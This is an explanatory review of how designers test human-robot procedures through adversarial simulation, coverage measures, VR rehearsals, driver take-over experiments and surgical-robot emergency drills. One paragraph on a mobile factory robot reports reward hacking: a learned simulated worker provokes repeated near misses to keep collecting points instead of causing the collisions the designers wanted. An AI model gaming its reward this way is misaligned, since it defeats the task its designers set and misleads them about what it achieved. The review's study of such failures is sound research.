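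The same three researchers had already tried a search in which the simulated person has no workflow. *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems*, their first paper on the subject, from 2020, adapts a method called adaptive stress testing to robot cells. Aerospace researchers had developed the method to look for failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. An algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of another aircraft, and learns from each run which disturbances bring the system closer to failure.

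In its original form, adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure, which requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. Huck leaves probabilities out because estimating them reliably for human behaviour would take a great deal of data, and the estimates would apply only to the task the data came from. His search can therefore find a dangerous movement without showing how often workers make it.

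Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, developed the idea further. Their virtual person can stop, walk forwards or turn in four ways, and can combine each with one of six postures, such as bending to the left. This gives 36 movements. Each movement lasts 0.2 seconds and a run consists of eight, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible runs. Including arm movements would have added many more, so the simulator instead checks at each step whether the person could reach the robot, including by reaching around a barrier.

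The algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which strong Go programs also use. It builds a tree in which each branch is a movement and each fork is the situation that results. At a fork, it either tries a new movement or repeats an earlier one, favouring those that led to danger or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new situation, it continues with random movements until the run ends. It then uses the result to update the value of every branch that led to that situation.

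The researchers tested the search on six robot cells, each with one deliberate safety flaw. People who had not worked on the method designed the cells, which reduced the risk that the hazards would be too easy to find. An unsafe state was a contact in which the force could exceed the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. Each search had ten attempts per cell, with up to 320 runs per attempt.

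| Safety flaw in the cell | Average runs needed, tree search | Average runs needed, random search | Failed attempts, tree / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed opening in a barrier is too close to the robot's path | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 / 0 |
| A sensor mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 / 4 |
| The robot slows down for people but can still hit a head too hard | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 / 1 |
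| The robot cannot always stop in time after someone crosses a light curtain | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Two robots stand side by side, and each scanner stops only its own | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 / 2 |
| The robot's speed limit ignores the weight of the part it carries | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 / 0 |

Tree search was faster than random search on average in all six cells. It failed in one of 60 attempts, while random search failed in seven of 60. This difference is suggestive but could be due to chance (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.06). The number of runs varied widely between attempts at the same cell, so the consistency across all six cells is better evidence than the result for any one cell.

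Tree search failed only once, in the cell with the sensor mat. A person could go round the mat on either side and reach behind the fence. The robot could hit them hard enough to exceed the limit on the left, but could only touch them gently on the right. The search found the gentle collision, which scored fairly well, and kept returning to this local optimum. Huck and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm is unsuitable for cells with several hazards, because it can find the same one repeatedly and miss a worse one.

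### From test cells towards a factory

The group's test case closest to a real installation is a mobile robot designed to deliver parts across a car factory floor where people work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) connected the robot's actual control software to a simulated robot and factory floor. The controller receives the worker's position, as it would from ceiling cameras, and predicts where the worker will go. If it fails to avoid someone, laser scanners on the robot trigger a stop.

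The simulated worker, which could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, was a policy that learned by trial and error to cause collisions. It found a gap between the areas that the front and rear scanners cover, and would wait for the robot to start passing before stepping into it. The researchers did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or the back of a moving one, because those are not the robot's fault.

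The better of two versions of the learned worker caused more collisions than a randomly moving one in 24 of the 27 comparisons the researchers counted. Its advantage was less consistent in finding different kinds of collision. Variety matters more to a safety engineer than the raw count, because a hundred collisions through the same gap need only one repair. The researchers distinguished up to nine kinds, according to factors such as direction and speed, and tested nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting. The learned worker found more kinds than the random one in four combinations, the same number in four and fewer in one.

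The other version of the learned worker received points at every time step for being close to the moving robot and many more for a collision, but a collision also ended the run. The simulated worker often provoked one near miss after another to keep collecting points. This is reward hacking, in which a learning program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Huck reports that the behaviour almost disappeared when the program received only the highest score of each run.

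Industry has shown some interest in the approach. Huck, Ledermann and colleagues worked on such a tool with researchers at the robot maker ABB (*Development of a Simulation-based Risk Assessment Tool for HRC Applications*, 2022). Two years later, however, Huck wrote in his dissertation that the techniques were not yet ready for real-world use. His experiments used only simulated robots, so they cannot show whether a search before installation would have prevented accidents afterwards.

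### Measuring what the tests have covered

If a search finds nothing, the designer needs to know what it tested. Coverage measures show this by listing what the tests should include and recording how much of that list has been tested. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) borrowed the approach from microchip design and applied it to a robot that hands an object to a person.

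*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) uses three such measures for a handover. The first records which requirements the tests have checked, and the second records which lines of the robot's code have run. The third, cross-product coverage, pairs everything the person might do with everything the robot might do. The person can fail to activate the robot, send only the first of two signals, walk away, or show any of eight combinations of gaze, hand pressure and hand position. The robot can time out, release the object or keep hold of it.

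Cross-product coverage would suit the bracket handover. One of the pairs would be "the worker rests a hand on the bracket without pulling" and "the gripper times out", which is how the bracket falls. If no test had produced this pair, the designer would see a gap in the table. The code measure would be less useful because a bench test in which nobody touches the bracket again after the first contact would run the timeout code. The designer could then mark that code as covered without considering what the worker was waiting for.

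It is less clear that aiming for coverage finds more faults than testing at random. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in the software of a simple simulated car and found that coverage had only a very slight advantage. They expect it to help more with complex, mature software, but did not test this. Huck lists coverage measures as future work for his search, since a risk score alone does not show what the search has left out.

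### Scenarios written by programs

More recent work varies the whole situation as well as the person's movements. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes a generator for a robot that carries orders from a kitchen to a table. Scenarios score higher if the robot gets stuck, hits something or exceeds 0.8 metres per second, so the generator tends to produce narrow aisles and crowds. *RoboVAST* (2026) combines different environments, tasks and robot settings in large test campaigns, on the grounds that some interactions appear only when the simulation runs.

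A search can also target the machine's mistakes. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) considers a robot arm at a conveyor belt whose learned vision system may make errors. The tests search for cases where an error lets the arm come too close to the operator.

With language models, researchers can specify human behaviour without programming every movement. *SocRATES* (2024) uses a model to turn a description of a pedestrian into a behaviour tree, a structured set of rules for choosing actions. The researchers had to add gestures to their pedestrian simulator so that a simulated person could, for example, wait for a signal from the robot.

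In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a model that can interpret images to test a mobile robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics. They gave the model a labelled map, the robot's route and a safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. The model generated activities that might make the robot violate the requirement, such as workers sorting packages, and planned where each person would walk. After a simulated run, it revised its plan using the distances between the robot and the people. The robot's behaviour varied more in these scenarios than in those of the baseline method, which helped to reveal where the robot was unpredictable. As in Huck's experiments, the robot was only simulated.

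### Would anyone really do that?

An engineer who receives a list of dangerous behaviours may object that nobody would behave that way. Unlike a worker, a program rewarded for collisions has no reason to avoid pain or finish a job. Huck accepts that without suitable rules, a search can return unrealistic behaviour, which wastes computing time and may distract people from the real dangers. Some of the reported danger may also be unrealistic. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans*, the estimate of force ignores the robot's direction of movement, so the search can report a hazard when the robot is moving away from the person.

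Error distance, the number of human errors in a sequence, helps engineers decide which hazards to address first. A collision caused by a single omission is hard to dismiss as far-fetched, while one that takes four errors can wait. This ranking requires no data on how often people make mistakes.

However, the distance is a count of errors, not weighted by how likely each one is. A tired worker might forget every day to stand still for two seconds at the end of a handover. Pressing stop instead of taking hold of the bracket would be strange, but both errors have a distance of 1. The measure also does not reflect motives. A worker who deliberately skips three steps to save time has a distance of 3, although everyone on the shift may do the same. And an average distance of 2.6, the best result in the experiment with 300 runs, is not close to the plan when a sequence has only six actions.

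The distance also measures only the order of actions. A worker who does everything in the right order but walks unusually fast still has a distance of zero. *Virtual Adversarial Humans* has no nominal sequence to compare with, so Huck and colleagues leave it to a person to replay each case and judge whether it is realistic.

Others try to build plausibility into the search itself. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) search for dangerous behaviour by other road users around an automated car. Their algorithm chooses only where each road user is heading, and a traffic simulator trained on data generates their movements. This should rule out absurd manoeuvres, but the results then depend on what the simulator has learned. Wu and colleagues have their model check whether each person's movements fit the scenario and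 are physically possible. This catches contradictions, but the model may miss its own errors about how people behave.

For the bracket handover, it would be sensible to weigh how plausible a behaviour is against the drawbacks of the repair. If a strange sequence reveals that a sensor mat is too narrow, a wider mat also protects people who reach the same spot in a more ordinary way. But if the repair would slow down every handover, the designer has reason to find out first whether workers ever behave that way, which the simulation can't show.

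### Why a clean search is not a certificate

Like any rehearsal, a search can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none, because it tries only a small fraction of the possible behaviours. It can also miss hazards outside the limits the designer set. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans*, for example, each run covers 1.6 seconds of behaviour, which is long enough for a person to reach around a fence but too short for the three-second timeout in the bracket handover to expire.

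Formal verification covers every possibility in its model, so Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues tried combining it with simulation. They described the worker and the robot as simple machines that move from one state to another when an event occurs, such as a button press. An algorithm found every sequence of events that could lead to a collision in this model, and the simulator ran these sequences in detail. The formal model leaves out how long anything takes so that it includes cases in which the robot stops too late, and the simulator shows whether that would really happen.

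With 500 runs, the combined method found significantly more unsafe sequences than either tree search or random search in both test cells. Tree search did better than random search in the cell where unsafe sequences were rare, but worse where they were common. This suggests that a guided search is most useful when a procedure is already fairly safe.

In the more complex cell, the formal model still missed 11 of the 55 unsafe behaviours that the simulator confirmed. In some of these, a worker bending over the part pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. Tree search found this because the simulated worker had elbows, whereas in the formal model pressing the button was always a deliberate step. The researchers point out that a simulation can miss real-world hazards in the same way. Less seriously, the formal model also flagged 39 behaviours that turned out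 to be harmless in simulation, mainly because it divided the workspace into coarse areas.

A designer cannot convert the safe runs into an accident rate either, because the algorithm selects behaviour for how dangerous it is, not how common it is among workers. After a search that finds nothing, the designer can record which actions, speeds and sequence lengths it included, which unsafe states it looked for and how many runs it made. It would also help to plant a few known flaws in the same model and repeat the search. If the search misses them, finding nothing the first time is very weak evidence that the procedure is safe.

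## Real people rehearsing with a simulated machine

A search algorithm can find many ways for a worker to get hurt, but it cannot show which of them would happen to someone who had read the printed instruction. Designers learn this by having a real person work with the simulated arm. A volunteer can complete perhaps a few dozen bracket handovers in an afternoon, so each session needs careful planning.

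### A session from briefing to revision

The designers first choose a procedure and divide it into steps small enough to check one at a time. They mark the critical steps, where a mistake could injure someone or leave the worker and the robot waiting for each other. In the bracket handover, these are the grasp, the release, and the restart after a stop. The virtual arm should follow the same rules as the real robot's software and have the same delays.

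Participants should resemble the people who will do the job and get the same briefing. If new workers at the factory receive a printed card and two minutes with a colleague, so should the participants. An engineer who also tells them that the light responds to a pull will hide a flaw in the procedure during the test. Participants do need practice with the headset, or their clumsiness with it will look like a fault in the procedure. They can practise by stacking virtual boxes, so that they learn to use the headset without learning about the handover.

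Rehearsals start with normal runs, which show whether people can follow the instruction at all. For the bracket handover, these runs may be enough to expose the circular wait.

Once the normal runs succeed, the designers add faults and ambiguous signals, such as glare on the lamp or an arm that stops a few centimetres short. Participants should not be able to guess when these will come. In a driving experiment, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025) sent the request to take over at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started, and varied the order of the scenarios between drivers. Some participants should meet a fault early and others late because, in research cited by Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues, an early drop in a robot's reliability affected people's trust differently from a later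 one.

The simulator records every movement and button press, and a camera and microphone record the session. In the debriefing, before the designers reveal any fault, they ask the participant what he or she thought the arm was doing, because people who have already heard the explanation may sincerely remember suspecting it even if they did not.

The designers then revise the procedure and repeat the session with new participants, because the first group now knows about the fault. Experience alone also makes a large difference. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that people resumed control of a car an average of one second faster the second time. The repeat session should include the normal runs as well as the one that failed, because a patch can introduce new vulnerabilities, as Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) warn in *How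 AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

### When a hidden person plays the machine

Early in a project, the robot's software may not exist yet. A hidden person can then control the virtual arm while the participant believes it acts by itself. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, and it is a good way to find out whether people notice the amber lamp, how long they will wait, and which words on the card confuse them.

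However, using a hidden operator conceals the machine's errors. An operator who sees the worker hesitate will open the gripper when the hand looks ready, so the circular wait never happens. The operator also knows that a sleeve brushing the bracket is not a pull. Some evidence suggests that people are unusually good at this kind of adjustment. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment at the University of Newcastle in which teams of people did better than teams that included a robot player, and the human players were better at understanding their partner and adjusting what they did. Nobody in that experiment was posing as a machine, but the result suggests that a hidden operator would make the team look better than it will be with the real robot.

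The speed of the person playing the machine can also make the results misleading. In PARTNR, people finished household tasks sooner with the faster of two language models. That difference would have disappeared if a quick-thinking person had played both models.

Designers can limit these problems by making the operator behave more like the planned software. They can restrict the operator to the data that the robot's sensors would provide, write a rule for every action, and add the delay they expect from the robot. They can also schedule errors, for example by having the operator treat every twentieth light touch as a pull, but only errors they have thought of. A hidden-operator study can therefore justify rewriting a confusing instruction, but its success rate is weak evidence of how often handovers will succeed with the real software.

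### What to measure

A worker can end up with the bracket by luck or by ignoring the instruction, so that outcome alone is too crude a measure. The table shows how six measures would apply to the handover.

| Measure | In the bracket handover | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds from the amber light to the first touch | A quick response may be the wrong one |
| Quality of the action | Whether the worker supports the full weight before the gripper opens | A good result reached by breaking the rules |
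| Steps omitted | Whether the worker stands still while the arm withdraws | Steps that the simulator does not let anyone skip |
| Answers during a pause | What the worker thinks the arm is waiting for | Confusion that arises after the pause |
| Workload | Ratings of effort after a run, or results on a second task | Short peaks within a run |
| Communication | What the worker tells the supervisor, and when | Misunderstandings that nobody voices |

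To question a worker during a run, the designers freeze the simulation without warning and blank out the view. They then ask which colour the light was, what the arm is waiting for and what it will do next. A worker who says the arm is waiting for a hand, when it is waiting for a pull, has misread the machine, even if the handover then succeeds. A worker also learns from the questions what to pay attention to, so it is wise to pause only some runs and to analyse that worker's later runs separately.

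Workload is usually self-reported. On a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, participants rate mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Designers can also give participants a second task, such as counting tones, and see how much worse they do at it when the handover gets difficult.

A questionnaire at the end of a session is convenient but can distort the result. Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues cite evidence that trust ratings given after a run depend too heavily on how it began and ended. They list bodily responses, pupil size and the efficiency of movements as objective measures to use alongside questionnaires.

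IDA, a US defence research institute, proposes a framework for assessing a team's capabilities, its interactions and the outcome, using matching measures for people and machines. If testers assess a person's attention and judgement, they should also assess how the machine processes information and makes decisions. For the handover, this means recording both what the worker intended by each touch and how the software classified it. Without both records, the designers could see that the gripper opened too soon, but not whether the software had misclassified the touch or the worker had misread the machine.

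### Raising the difficulty

Even good measures can be misleading if designers average them over mostly easy runs. Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University developed joint activity testing to avoid this. The method tests people and a machine together while the task gets harder and the machine's performance ranges from strong to poor.

Their largest published example involves a screen-based warning tool with no physical body, so it is relevant to testing joint procedures but not to physical handovers. The researchers asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each assess ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about the patient. Sometimes they had no help from AI, and at other times they saw a predicted risk of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both.

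When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse and mistook emergencies for routine cases and vice versa, including some cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes on the patient's data made little difference once the prediction appeared as a solid red bar.

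An average would hide the cases in which the tool is dangerous. Suppose the tool is at its best in nine cases out of ten and at its worst in the tenth. If we take the middle of each range, a 60% improvement and a 108% decline, the average is an improvement of about 43%, which looks like a strong reason to buy the tool. This rough calculation assumes that the percentages share a baseline, but any similar average would also hide the dangerous tenth case.

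For the bracket handover, the designers could raise the difficulty in two ways. The worker might serve one arm, then two, then two while the supervisor asks questions. The light might be correct, late or wrong. Combining the three levels of each gives nine conditions, and the designers would look for the point where performance drops sharply.

Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, also want to use the trend to predict how a team will cope with untested situations. This is reasonable when a team's performance declines gradually as load rises. But the trend would not have revealed the circular wait, which depends on the logic of the instruction and can lead to a dropped bracket even in the easiest condition. Performance may also follow a smooth trend up to the last tested point and then collapse.

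Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. Most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, which would leave two or three people for each of the nine conditions unless each person did several. Having people repeat the task saves money, but they are no longer beginners when they repeat it.

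### Taking back control of an automated car

By far the largest body of results on people rehearsing with simulated machines is about drivers taking over from automated cars. The car usually warns the driver when it reaches a situation it cannot handle, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies, all but five of them done in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. To find what caused the differences, they looked at experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

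| Change in the experiment | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time between the warning and the danger | 1.35 s slower |
| A handheld device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
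| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five studies or fewer for each comparison.

The effect of warning time is the most awkward for a designer, because drivers with more time took longer to respond, so response time depends partly on the procedure itself. Zhang and colleagues cite two extremes. People who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took an average of 0.87 seconds, while people who saw a 60-second countdown waited almost 20 seconds. The second group could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research distinguish more clearly between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation.

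A short warning can be unsafe even when the average take-over time is short. Martens and Zhang (2020), presenting the meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose that individual take-over times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. About seven drivers in a thousand would then need more than seven seconds to begin responding, and an experiment with 30 drivers would probably include none of them.

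Martens and Zhang also note that the meta-analysis covers take-over time but not take-over quality. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane would still have a short take-over time.

### Seven seconds on a simulated motorway

Liang and colleagues measured how well drivers took over from a self-driving car, as well as how quickly. Their 57 drivers sat in a stationary, three-screen simulator of a car driving itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The drivers had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return. Many earlier experiments also gave drivers seven seconds, while Mercedes-Benz gives them ten on real roads.

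Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. In the task, drivers watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when its position matched the current target, its last position or the one before that, depending on the version. All the drivers had heard what the automation could and could not do, and had practised for ten minutes.

No driver crashed, but heavier traffic made all six measures of the take-over worse: drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, and felt less safe, less satisfied and more pressed for time. The memory task affected fewer measures. Drivers came closer to a collision and felt more at risk, but did not report having significantly less time.

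That result is a good reason to use several measures. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks on take-over time, but here such a task reduced the safety margin. Asking drivers whether seven seconds was long enough would not have revealed the effect either.

Liang and colleagues also looked at how much time drivers have left after responding. They conclude that five to six seconds is best for safety and comfort, and that more adds little. The experiment supports this only weakly. Every driver had a seven-second warning, so the time left was seven seconds minus the driver's take-over time. Drivers with five or six seconds left were the ones who responded within one or two. They may have done better because they were more skilled, or because the scenarios in which they responded quickly were easier. The experiment cannot show that slow drivers would do equally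 well with more time, and it provides almost no information about what happens with more than six seconds left.

The drivers generally wanted a longer warning, especially when they had been slow to take over. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car set the warning's length by predicting the driver's take-over time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. On average, this rule came 13% closer to the drivers' stated preferences than a fixed seven-second warning did, but none of the drivers experienced it.

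The proposed rule would give some slower drivers less warning than faster ones. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds of warning, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40. The warning would not return to 9.35 seconds until the prediction reached 4.05 seconds. Smoothing the rule would fix this in theory, and new drivers could then try the smoothed rule in the simulator.

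Other experiments suggest that the best warning time depends on what the driver has to do in response. Liang and colleagues describe one in which drivers chose among warning times of three, four, five and six seconds, and most often preferred four. They also describe a 2025 experiment on two-stage warnings, in which drivers get ready at the first signal and act at the second. Drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the signals. With a nine-second gap, they paid more attention to their other task, even though the first signal was meant to get them ready.

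Rehearsals can also vary the wording of the take-over request. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) compares a plain "Please take over" with messages that add information about the danger. It uses a simulator connected to a vehicle and varies the warning time and the driver's other task. In this procedure, touching the brake immediately ends the automation and gives the driver control of speed and steering. A driver who brakes lightly to gain time to think would therefore also have to start steering. A rehearsal should check whether drivers know this, because a test that measures only the time until they brake would count this response as a prompt take-over.

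Researchers sometimes exclude data that would be useful to a designer. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants had a warning of 4, 8 or 12 seconds with a visible countdown. The researchers excluded five of the 42 participants, including two because of problems with the simulated autopilot and one who had carried out the task incorrectly. These exclusions make sense in a comparison of warning times, but in a rehearsal, a participant who misunderstood the task may have revealed a fault in the briefing, and the response to a failing autopilot could be the most valuable recording.

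In the same experiment, the experimenter told the participant to start another task about 60 seconds before each warning. After a few rounds, people may learn that this instruction means a warning is coming, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a warning responded about half a second faster.

### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft

Military pilots face a harder version of the take-over problem when they work with uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilot has to follow what several of these jets are doing while flying their own, and cannot simply take the controls of one several kilometres away.

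Research on human-machine teams gives little basis for predicting how well such rehearsals will work. *Human control of AI systems* describes a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments on these teams. Most took place in laboratories, using simulated command tasks, emergency rescues and other computer games, and the reviewers found a severe lack of testing in real settings. Defence organisations have repeatedly called for more such testing.

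DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme on modelling teams of people and AI. Such models could help choose which situations pilots should rehearse, but a simulated pilot has the same limitations as the simulated partners in Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR.

An announcement that pilots have successfully directed uncrewed aircraft in a simulator is weak evidence by itself. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how many pilots took part, how many aircraft each directed, whether the real software or a hidden operator controlled the aircraft, and which faults the testers introduced. The most informative result would be how pilots responded when an aircraft lost contact or misinterpreted an order. Military organisations have good reasons to keep some of these details secret, but without them the public cannot tell whether an exercise tested the procedures hard or only demonstrated them.

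### A maintenance rehearsal in virtual reality

Factories are a simpler setting, and virtual reality lets operators try a workstation while it is still easy to change. In *Digital Toolkit for Human-Centered Machine Design* (2025), Valentini, Weistroffer and colleagues rehearsed a maintenance procedure for an automated machine that cuts ceramic slabs. The worker alternates between a control screen and the cutting discs, so the procedure is a joint one even though the machine is not a robot that works alongside people.

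The researchers connected a simulated machine to a working copy of its control screen, so that a command on the screen moved the discs shown in the headset. Three people with an engineering background navigated the menus, used a gauge to check the distance between the discs and the conveyor belt, and checked a safety sensor.

The gauge check took between 6 minutes 34 seconds and 7 minutes 22 seconds, more than the other two tasks combined. It also produced 13 of the 23 errors. Valentini and colleagues considered it the most critical part and recommended improving both the physical task and the screen.

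Their figures support this less clearly than they seem to. The gauge check had the most errors partly because it took longest. People made about 0.6 errors per minute on it, roughly the same as on the sensor check, but more than 1.1 per minute on the menus. Valentini and colleagues also describe the gauge check as the least efficient task, judged by how many unnecessary actions people took. But the lowest individual efficiency score, 0.60, came from a participant using the menus, and the average scores for the gauge check and the menus were almost the same. A designer with time to fix only one task should therefore consider the consequences of each error, because a wrongly set cutting disc could damage the machine, while opening the wrong menu is a nuisance.

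The rehearsal also made some failures difficult to observe. A panel listed every step and marked the current one, and the software activated each button only when its step came up. These aids help people complete the procedure, but a worker on the factory floor could forget a step or do it too early. Hiding the list and activating all the buttons would better test whether people do the steps in order.

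Testing three participants also has a good chance of missing common mistakes. If one worker in ten would make a particular error, the probability that at least one of three randomly chosen workers makes it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With 20 workers, it rises to 88%.

*Virtual Reality for Safe Integration of Collaborative Robots* is closer to the bracket handover. It describes a system in which an operator shares a virtual workstation with a robot controlled by the same program that will later run on the real one. Its evidence is a preliminary validation and user feedback, which pointed to differences from the real task in execution time and mental load. Neither this work nor the ceramics study compares a robot cell before and after a change prompted by a rehearsal. The case for virtual reality in robot cells therefore still rests mainly on its ability to expose problems early, and there is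 little direct evidence that the resulting changes make the work safer.

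## Whole-team drills around a real surgical robot

Testing one volunteer in a headset can show whether a worker understands a procedure, but not whether six people will get in one another's way around a heavy machine. Surgical teams have tested this with real robots. In robotic surgery, long instruments enter the patient through small tubes called ports, and the robot's arms attach, or dock, to the ports. If the patient bleeds heavily, the heart stops or the equipment fails, the team may have to do an emergency undocking, which means pulling out the instruments, detaching the arms and moving the robot away so that someone can operate or resuscitate directly.

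The surgeon operates the arms of these robots from a console (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026, *When seconds matter*). In all the commercial systems considered in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024), the surgeon sits apart from the patient and the rest of the team, sometimes several metres away. The drills therefore test how people work together around a machine, rather than how they cooperate with an autonomous partner.

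### Who does what when the patient bleeds

In *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool*, Shakir, Lingam and colleagues (2025) include their unit's emergency protocol for the da Vinci Xi, a robot with four arms on one cart. The protocol depends on whether the surgeon can control bleeding by pressing on it with a robotic arm. The first assistant and the scrub nurse work at the bedside in sterile gowns, while the circulating nurse is not sterile and moves around the room.

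| Role | Bleeding controlled by a robotic arm | Bleeding out of control, or heart or breathing failing |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Raises the alarm and scrubs | The same |
| First assistant | Removes the instruments and undocks the arms, except the one controlling the bleeding | Removes two instruments and undocks two arms |
| Scrub nurse | Prepares the sterile tray for open surgery | Prepares the tray, removes two instruments and undocks two arms |
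| Circulating nurse | Drives the robot away and watches for obstacles | The same |
| Anaesthetist | No task listed | No task listed |

In a later study by Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, the expert panel said that when bleeding is out of control, the anaesthetist should lead the resuscitation, tell the team how urgent the situation is, and prepare for chest compressions or defibrillation.

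Two people are most likely to obstruct each other when they undock the arms together. If the first assistant and the scrub nurse stand on opposite sides of the patient, each takes the two arms on their own side. If they stand on the same side, the nurse takes the near arms and the assistant reaches across for the far ones. A pair used to working on opposite sides could easily both go for the near arms when they stand on the same side. The far arms would then stay docked, and the circulating nurse could not drive the robot away until every arm was detached.

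When a robot arm is pressing on the bleeding, the cart has to stay too, so the bedside is still partly blocked when the surgeon arrives. The protocol therefore recommends using an outer arm for this, ideally one on the same side of the patient as the cart.

The table also shows that the scrub nurse could be overloaded when bleeding is out of control. The nurse has to prepare the tray and undock two arms, and the protocol does not specify which comes first. It recommends additional help but does not specify who should provide it.

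The list of roles also has a gap for power failures. It assigns driving the 840-kilogram cart to the circulating nurse alone, but Shakir and colleagues' instructions for moving the cart without power call for two people. Of the 25 nursing staff interviewed at a Brazilian hospital for *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* (Meneses, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), seven had been through an emergency undocking, and four of them attributed it to power failure, overheating or an unresponsive system. The drills described below all simulate bleeding or cardiac arrest instead.

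### Twenty emergencies with one team

In *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues (2015) describe drills in which a team practised switching from robotic to open surgery. Between May and December 2013, two surgeons, an anaesthetist and three nurses went through 20 simulated emergencies. They worked on an intubated mannequin attached to a da Vinci Si robot and tilted head down, as in a real prostate operation. The researchers filmed, timed and transcribed every drill.

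The switch took an average of 131 seconds. The most common error was a lack of task sequence, at 70%, presumably 14 of the 20 drills. Errors in moving the robot and loss of sterility were each at 50%, and conflicts over space were at 40%. Poor communication, lack of leadership and falling surgical devices were each at 25%.

In response, the team strengthened its leadership, defined roles more clearly, improved its knowledge and reorganised the room. In the last drill, it made no errors and took 55.2% less time than in the first drills.

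Of the changes, reorganising the room most clearly depends on using real equipment. Someone writing "drive the robot away" in a procedure can easily overlook an instrument table in the path.

### What a screen would probably miss

None of these studies ran the same emergency both on a screen and with a whole team, so it takes judgement to decide which failures can only be found in a real room. A program in which one person clicks through the steps could reveal a missing step or an impossible order, but it would be much less likely to reveal competition for space, overload, or misunderstandings between people who can't see each other.

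*Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (Krog, Spanager and colleagues, 2025) reports what six Danish teams said after a simulated massive bleed. The teams agreed that the circulating nurse was particularly busy, as the nurse had to fetch instruments, help the surgeon into a gown and move the robot at about the same time. Meanwhile, one console surgeon was frustrated at having nothing to do, because the robot left no room at the bedside. A designer who measured only the team's total workload would miss this imbalance.

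In one drill, the console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to switch to open surgery, and nobody answered. An assistant nurse said afterwards that people get so caught up in their own task that they forget to reply. He believed they had all known what was about to happen, but the surgeon, sitting apart from them, could not see that. Both anaesthetists who took part doubted the surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, since blood can collect outside the camera's view.

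Less experienced staff found the written emergency flowchart useful, but it also delayed them because they went through everyone's tasks in their heads before starting their own. Separate cards for each role might prevent this delay, but they would make it harder for people to notice when a colleague had missed a step.

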